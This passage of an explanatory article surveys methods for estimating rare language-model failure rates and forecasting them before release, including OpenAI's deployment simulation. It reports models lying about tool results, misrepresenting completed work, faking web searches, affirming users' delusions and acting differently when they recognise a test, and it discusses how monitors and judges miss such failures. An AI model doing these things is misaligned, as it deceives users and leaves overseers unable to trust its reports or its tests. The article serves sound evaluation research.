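Kim and colleagues searched for failures in ordinary-language prompts. They took nine templates based on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. A program calculated the correct answers. The models answered each problem several times, and a problem counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or there was a tie.

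The failures were often highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when 2/7 of certain balls were blue. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got a problem about fruit harvests wrong when it had to multiply 35 by 43. To find such patterns without testing every version, Kim and colleagues used a procedure called the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a set of prompts, at first with every value of every variable equally likely.
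2. Run the model on them and keep the prompts that fail.
3. Weight each failing prompt by its original probability divided by its probability under the current search, so that values the search already favours don't count too heavily.
4. Move the probabilities of each variable's values a tenth of the way towards their weighted shares among the failures, and repeat for ten rounds.

Suppose the coding agent's company describes requests by variables such as the task and the type of drive. If 5% of the drawn requests involve a shared drive, but 80% of the weighted failures do, the next round draws shared-drive requests 12.5% of the time, a tenth of the way from 5% to 80%. If the 80% figure stays the same, shared-drive requests make up about 54% of draws after ten rounds.

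The final estimate uses the same kind of weights as the clean-up example. Kim and colleagues also drew 10%, 30% or 50% of the final test prompts from the original distribution. When 10% of the prompts come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how far one surprising failure can move the estimate.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the fruit problem with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, that saving almost disappeared, because random errors that a larger vote would filter out were spread over many prompts. For all other combinations of model and problem, the saving was at most about 17-fold. There was hardly any saving when Gemini failed on 2.6% of prompts, because those failures were less concentrated.

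The lowest failure rate these experiments estimated from observed failures was 0.017%, or 17 in 100,000, so they did not measure a rate as low as 1 in 100,000. For combinations without any failures, Kim and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.00053%. This bound may be too low because it treats a million draws as independent, although the draws reused 16 to 40 saved answers per prompt.

The search also needs failures to guide its adjustments, so it keeps drawing prompts as before until it finds one. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 prompts have only about a 10% chance of producing a failure. Because the search adjusts each variable separately, it may also be slow to focus on a failure that requires an unusual combination of values.

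### Sampling rare replies to one prompt

Even if the company knows which prompt is risky, the elicitation probability may be too low to measure with repeated runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from physics to this problem. The paper estimates how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. It measures difficulty with a readability index that rises with characters per word and words per sentence. In the main experiment, the model added 100 tokens to the same opening each time.

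Their technique, transition path sampling, changes a story step by step. At each step, a program cuts the current story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule is designed so that, in the long run, each story appears with a probability proportional to

probability under the model × *e*^(*βs*),

where *s* is the story's difficulty score and *β* controls how strongly the sampling favours difficult stories. At *β* = 0, the program produces ordinary stories. At *β* = 1, a five-point higher score makes a story about 148 times as likely relative to its ordinary probability. The team raised *β* in ten stages, so that each stage began with stories close to what it needed.

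The next task is to recover the ordinary probabilities. Dorman and colleagues combined the stories from all stages with 200,000 ordinary ones and gave each a weight of

1 / Σₖ (*α*ₖ *e*^(*β*ₖ*s*) / *Z*ₖ),

where *α*ₖ is the share of stories from stage *k* and *Z*ₖ is the average of *e*^(*β*ₖ*s*) over ordinary stories. The values of *Z*ₖ are unknown, but the weighted stories also provide estimates of them. A program solves for the weights and the *Z*ₖ together, a method called MBAR. The share of stories above a given difficulty is then a weighted average, as in the clean-up example.

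According to the conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study stories with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. A comparison sample of about 4 million ordinary stories, which used a similar number of tokens, contained few or none in the most extreme ranges.

Successive stories share text, so formulas for independent samples don't apply. Dorman and colleagues instead calculated 96% confidence intervals by resampling whole chains of stories. They discarded the first 10% of each stage, which could still reflect its starting point, and excluded stages in which separate chains disagreed too much. They also compared the final estimates with those from half as many steps. Some estimates in the extreme ranges changed by nearly their full size, so the team thinks they probably have the right order of magnitude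 but aren't exact.

One of the hardest stories repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the readability index counted as an extremely long word. Many of the others weren't sophisticated prose either. A search for extreme scores finds whatever produces them, including flaws in the scoring. If the coding agent's company used an LLM judge to guide such a search, the search could turn up transcripts that the judge had scored wrongly.

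The method also needs a score that rises gradually as a reply gets closer to the failure. A detector that registers only whether files were deleted can't guide the search until a deletion happens. In such cases, Dorman and colleagues recommend substituting a smoother score, such as one from a model trained to rate replies.

### Sampling from an altered model

Evaluators can also sample replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. If the original model gives a reply a probability of one in a million and the copy gives it one in 100, the reply's weight is the ratio of the two, 0.0001. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates such a copy by adjusting the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely. In some cases the altered model writes only the beginning of the reply and the original model finishes it, which keeps the two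 probabilities closer together.

Large differences between the models make the estimate unstable, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the original model's probability is 5% higher than the copy's at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000, and that one reply could dominate the estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to fail more often while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, some as rare as one in a billion. When the event was the appearance of particular tokens, with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough. With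 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ averaged a factor of about 16.

Yang and colleagues also tried transition path sampling, which found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They suspect that small changes to existing replies rarely lead to isolated kinds of failure. This result does not refute the readability estimates, because they were comparing transition path sampling with their own method on different events. But the readability estimates have no independent check in the most extreme ranges, where ordinary sampling finds almost nothing.

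Sampling from an altered model can also miss some of the ways a failure happens. Suppose the coding agent can delete files in two equally likely ways, and training the copy makes only one of them common. Most samples will then give an estimate of about half the true probability, with a narrow confidence interval, as in the renaming-requests example.

Without altering the model, Liu and colleagues generate many replies at once, pausing at intervals to group the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose there are 100 partial replies with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look risky. The program can continue 50 copies drawn from the risky group and 50 from the other group. The copies split their group's total weight equally, so each copy from the risky group has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and each copy from the other group has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196. The estimated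 probability of failure is the total weight of the finished replies that fail.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, though poor grouping makes it less precise. If the company revises its definition of the failure, it can relabel the same replies and calculate a new estimate, although the grouping may suit the new definition less well.

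### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues used the elicitation probabilities of a set of test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. They measured these probabilities in three ways. The one that needed the least compute was to choose a specific harmful reply and calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. They also calculated the probability of a key word within that reply. The most realistic way, which needed the most compute, was to sample 100 or 500 replies to each prompt and count how many contained the key word.

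The next step transforms each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the transformation spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. For high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score then falls along a straight line:

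ln(share of prompts with a score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, they set the share to 1/*n*, which gives

*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*,

and convert the result back into a probability with *p* = *e*^(−*e*^(−*ψ*)).

Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. A line through these two points has *a* = −5.7 and *b* = −15.6, and gives the following forecasts:

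| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that one prompt in this many exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 26% |

The forecasts depend heavily on a few prompts. If the measured value for the one-in-1,000 prompt were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 13% to 29%.

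Jones and colleagues used the fitted line to forecast the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts and the share of prompts above a chosen threshold. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt runs once, which is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Most of the elicitation probabilities used for this came from the test set, and only the highest ones came from the fitted line. The company could estimate its failure rate by averaging the same mix of measured and forecast values.

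The main experiments covered requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them on sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

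Forecasts were more accurate when the probabilities were higher. In one experiment, models with different system prompts answered two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying themselves elsewhere. The average forecast error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about 15%. With repeated sampling of harmful replies, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 50%, in sets of up to 10,000 prompts.

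The coding agent's company would probably have to use repeated sampling, because an agent can delete files through many different sequences of commands. Repeated sampling adds noise that can distort the forecast. If each of 1,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of 1%, and the company ran each one 100 times, the highest observed failure rate would typically be 5% or 6%. The fitted line would then predict even higher values in larger sets, although no prompt's true probability exceeds 1%. Rerunning the ten prompts with the highest observed rates would expose the problem, because their rates would fall back towards 1%.

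### Checking the assumptions

The methods rest on different assumptions about where rare failures occur, which prompts the model will receive and how well the detector works:

| Method | Rare failures | Prompts | Detector | Sign of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra runs for known risky requests | Occur mostly in the requests that engineers chose | Share of each kind in real traffic is known | Correct yes-or-no labels | A failure among the other requests |
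| Cross-entropy search | Appear early in the search and share a few features | Variables describe real prompts, with known frequencies | Correct yes-or-no labels | Repeated searches settle on different prompts |
| Transition path sampling | Can be reached through gradual changes to a reply | The chosen prompt matters in real use | A score that rises gradually | Chains disagree, or estimates change as they get longer |
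| Extreme-value forecasting | Highest scores follow a straight line | Future prompts resemble test prompts | Accurate measurement of small probabilities | Forecasts fail on a larger set of prompts |

The test can't detect some wrong assumptions. If a new feature made clean-up requests ten times as common, the rate of deletions would rise about tenfold, but repeating the test with the old weights would give the same estimate. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, so their accuracy figures don't cover changes in how people use a model. The company has to compare its test prompts with recent traffic to notice such a change.

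At such low rates, even a detector with a specificity of 99.99% would raise about 1,000 false alarms in 10 million ordinary runs, compared with 100 real deletions. The weighted test would raise far fewer, but a single false alarm among the 1,000 other requests would increase the estimate a hundredfold. People should therefore read every marked run, which is practical when there are only about 100. Reading them would not recover deletions the detector missed.

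The company can also test an estimation method on a more common failure whose rate it can measure directly. If that failure happens about once in 1,000 runs, 100,000 ordinary runs would contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. A method that gets this rate badly wrong is unlikely to do better at 1 in 100,000. A correct estimate is only moderate evidence that the method will work at the lower rate, because the rarer failures may have different causes.

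## Measuring and predicting failure rates in real use

The company with the coding agent can count failures in its own logs, but outsiders depend on the rates developers choose to publish. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several rates based on their users' conversations. OpenAI has also tried to forecast such rates before releasing a model and then compared its forecasts with the rates after release.

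### Rates that developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often two models deceived users by misrepresenting their own reasoning or actions, which would include making a false claim about tests. A language model read the chain of thought (the thinking behind each reply) and flagged about 4.8% of replies from an older model, o3, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI describes the conversations as representative of real traffic but doesn't state how many there were.

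On an internal test set, 81% of the replies that the detector flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. The 81% is a positive predictive value, so it doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the 2.1% becomes an estimated true rate of 2.5% if the detector raised no false alarms, but 0.1% if its specificity was 98%. The comparison between the models is more reliable. If the detector had the same error rates for both, o3 deceived users more than twice as often as GPT-5 Thinking.

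OpenAI also had a model with web access check the facts in replies to representative prompts. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22.0% of o3's. The share of individual claims with a major or minor error was 4.5% for GPT-5 Thinking and 12.7% for o3. GPT-5 Thinking's error rate was thus 78% lower when measured per reply, but 65% lower when measured per claim. People who independently checked the claims agreed with the fact-checking model's verdicts 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the fact-checking model tended to find more real errors than the people did.

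*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Claude could "disempower" a user, for example by confirming a delusion. The Anthropic study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. In 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), it found signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. The team considers this second rate a lower bound, because users who later regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

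That narrow interval covers only sampling error. In a comparison with human labels, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. But a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe", so this result is weak evidence that the severe count is accurate. The screening model also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

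| Published rate | Unit | Sample | Detector | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by GPT-5 Thinking, 2.1% | Reply | Representative conversations, number not stated | Model that reads the chain of thought | None reported |
| Major factual errors by GPT-5 Thinking, 4.8% | Reply | Representative prompts, number not stated | Model with web access | None reported |
| Severe potential to distort reality, 0.076% | Conversation | 1.5 million conversations from one week | Two Claude models | Two co-authors from outside Anthropic, but no separate check of the labels reported |

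Sharma and colleagues published their detector's instructions, so anyone can try them on other transcripts, but outsiders can't repeat the original count because the conversations are private.

An overall rate also depends on what people use the model for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development.

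### How deployment simulation works

A published rate describes a model that people already use. To forecast the rates of an unreleased model, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay conversations with its predecessor:

1. Remove identifying information from recent conversations and draw user messages from them at random. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
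2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Write and freeze instructions for an LLM judge for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of new replies that the judge marks is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same judge and instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

Suppose the coding agent's company replays 50,000 requests with a new version and finds 20 false claims about tests. The forecast is 0.04% per request. If the rate after release is 0.06%, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5. It would be too high by the same factor if the rate were 0.027%. Williams and colleagues treat the two errors alike:

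multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast).

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions. Each forecast required conversations with an earlier model, so the four deployments allowed three forecasts. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which 11 involved disallowed content. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's result.

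The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, Codex, the API, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Rates may differ in those groups.

The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models came out. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but, by its own account, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

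### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about this research, gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across all the forecasts. This figure isn't in the paper, but the median of the 20 errors in its table for GPT-5.4 is also about 1.5. The much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4's rates will equal GPT-5.2's also has a median error of about 1.5.

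The results for individual categories show more of a difference. Here are five of them, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

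Lying about tools, which includes inventing a tool's results, is the category closest to the coding agent's false claims. The simulation correctly predicted that its rate would triple. But it also predicted large falls in fabricated facts and in calculator hacking, which means using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Both rose, and the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

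In its registered test, the team scored each forecast *p* by how probable it made the observed number of failures, *K* among *N* replies:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly higher, and therefore worse (p = 0.66), so the test gave no evidence that simulation was better overall. A few categories dominated the average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

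Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows before the release which categories will change. Dividing the categories this way also puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, since by definition it is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second.

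The other comparison was with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine categories of disallowed content. For each category, the team fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

ln(rate in real use) = *α* × ln(failure rate on challenging prompts) + *β*.

The simulation scored better than these estimates in six of the nine categories, and better on average (p = 0.047). The team had corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation.

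OpenAI's most quoted result is about predicting whether failure rates would rise or fall. Across all three forecasts, disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). With the deception categories included, the simulation's accuracy was 84%. But three of the challenging prompts' six errors were in the extremism category, where no model failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven. The simulation's main advantage here may be that it can detect changes the challenging prompts are too few or too narrow to detect.

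### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Suppose the coding agent's company does the same and gets these results:

| Measurement of the new version | Failure rate per request |
|---|---|
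| Replay of the old version's conversations | 0.020% |
| Replay of its own conversations | 0.025% |
| Real use | 0.040% |

The first two rates differ only in the conversations used, so the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.25. The last two should match if the simulation is realistic, so the factor of 1.6 between them comes from the simulation. Together, the two errors make the forecast too low by a factor of 2. In other cases they can partly cancel.

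For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. A perfectly realistic simulation would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and say they have since fixed this. The fix still needs a test on a new release.

Chance also affects estimates of rare failures. If the forecasts used about 200,000 replies, the rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking represents only three or four cases. That is too few for a precise estimate, but chance alone would almost never produce so few if the true rate in the simulation were 35.2 per 100,000. OpenAI puts the practical limit of these experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Estimating rarer failures requires methods such as extreme-value forecasting or weighted samples.

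OpenAI has published some forecasts in system cards before the outcomes were known. Just before releasing GPT-5.4, it estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. The April forecast used a more realistic simulation but was further off in this category, at 36.5 per 100,000 compared with a measured rate of 63.4 after release. These figures may treat safeguards outside the model differently, however. For the next model, OpenAI forecast violations in 0.056% of replies and warned that its estimates sometimes have "significant biases" (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

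### Finding a failure nobody was looking for

The method includes an automatic search for new kinds of failure because forecasts cover only known categories. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team later ran the search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it found the behaviour, even though the original conversations came from GPT-5. The search would have caught the problem before release if OpenAI had run it then.

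After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. The team assumed the search would catch any type that appeared at least ten times. A failure with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new types at or above this rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

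The calculation depends on the search always finding any behaviour that appears ten times. The evidence for this comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common. Williams and colleagues themselves call this evidence limited.

### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also addresses the problem that models may behave differently in tests. Suppose the coding agent makes false claims in 1% of sessions when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.1% when it does. If it recognises 99% of test sessions, the measured failure rate is 0.11%. If it also mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests, the rate in real use is 0.96%, nearly nine times as high, and running more test sessions would not reduce this error.

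OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Transformer reports a similar concern about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Apollo, which tested the model, said that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, because it so often recognised tests.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with six groups of conventional tests, which included coding and maths benchmarks. They used three measures:

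| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The chain of thought discusses oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The copy usually identified conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

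The simulation comes much closer to real use than conventional tests do, though the last two measures are somewhat lower than in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the gap exists because tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious. Those two measures also miss any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Redwood Research argues that if models often notice audits and can hide their reasoning, we shouldn't expect alignment assessments to catch even consistently misaligned models. The first measure addresses this objection better, because a model that can't tell a simulation from real use can't deliberately behave differently in it.

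### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent is harder than replaying a chat, since a single reply can involve hundreds of commands. The files and services they depend on may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

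- the original session, so that identical commands could get identical results, including errors;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past commands and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. A language model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

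This shows only that one model couldn't tell the sessions apart. Simulated timeouts might look realistic but occur half as often as real ones, which would make the coding agent's measured failure rate too low. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones, which is more reassuring. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 in internal use, but no later rates to compare them with.

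In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method to look for serious misbehaviour by coding agents, which a detector scored from 0 to 4. Both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither ever scored 4. OpenAI found no new kind of severe misbehaviour. The detector's sensitivity to known kinds was 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that people had scored as 3.

The detector was much less sensitive to kinds of failure that its instructions didn't describe. When OpenAI removed the description of a known category to simulate a new one, the detector scored 95% of the serious cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Since people mainly reviewed cases that scored 3 or 4, they could easily have missed a new kind of serious failure. OpenAI says it is adding checks for unusual cases with lower scores.

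### Repeating the method with public conversations

Outside researchers can also replay conversations if they have suitable ones. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, tried this with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and graded the replies in 19 categories. They compared the results with rates from OpenAI's private traffic.

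For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in real use. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but often not to compare two versions of a model. In the main study, estimates based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing.

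The six categories most connected with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting work completion, had errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. Even if the other 13 categories had been perfect, with an error factor of 1, the ordinary average over all 19 would be about 12, so the reported average of three can't be an ordinary average that includes these errors. It may be on a logarithmic scale, which gives extreme errors less influence, or the two figures may cover different models.

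These errors probably arose because WildChat contains few conversations of the relevant kind. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, before most people used agents. About two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A model has little opportunity to lie about a tool when it has no reason to use one. Giving more weight to the long conversations with tools wouldn't help much, because there are so few of them. Someone outside the company would therefore need a different collection to predict the coding agent's false claims about tests.

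Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error in the deception categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But for concealed uncertainty, where the judgment depends on whether the model was uncertain, the error roughly tripled.

### Changes in what users ask

Deployment simulation assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If a new version of the coding agent can work unattended overnight, users will give it longer tasks, and last month's sessions will contain few examples of them. Williams and colleagues reply that changes in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused only modest errors. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

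They also recommend using the most recent conversations. In most categories, rates varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation.

The simulation is also limited to one reply. Suppose the old version of the coding agent ran the tests early in a session. If the replay starts after that point, the new version receives the results and has no chance to skip the tests. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude had endorsed a user's belief in a conspiracy over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. If the replay starts late in such a conversation, a new model that would have objected at the start receives a long history of agreement, which might influence its reply. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary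 experiments, but give no figures.

### The same judge before and after release

Because the same judge grades both the simulation and the real conversations, its errors can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the judge misses half of the failures in both, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate. False alarms can have the same effect. The measured rate for misrepresenting work completion was 256 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 259 for GPT-5.4, with a forecast of 281. A judge with a specificity of 99.75% would wrongly flag about 250 per 100,000 replies even if neither model ever misrepresented its work. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the close match between forecast and outcome can't rule it out.

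Williams and colleagues say they reused judges that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, and describe their rates as the output of a fixed, possibly imperfect procedure. They also warn that several categories depend on an honest and readable chain of thought, which future models may not provide.

The judge could also favour its own company's models. Sheahan and Carroll raise this concern about a separate experiment, in which an OpenAI model graded replies from 15 models by four developers. They repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same preferences.

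The main study lists OpenAI as every author's affiliation, and only OpenAI has the conversations. Publicly registering the forecasts made it harder to change them later unnoticed. The team also disclosed results that count against its method, including two corrections that made the comparisons less favourable. Outsiders can check the arithmetic in the published tables but not the judge's labels. To check the labels, an independent reviewer would need to read a random sample of the replies that the judge marked in each category and a larger sample of those it didn't mark. For some categories, the reviewer would also need the chain of thought.
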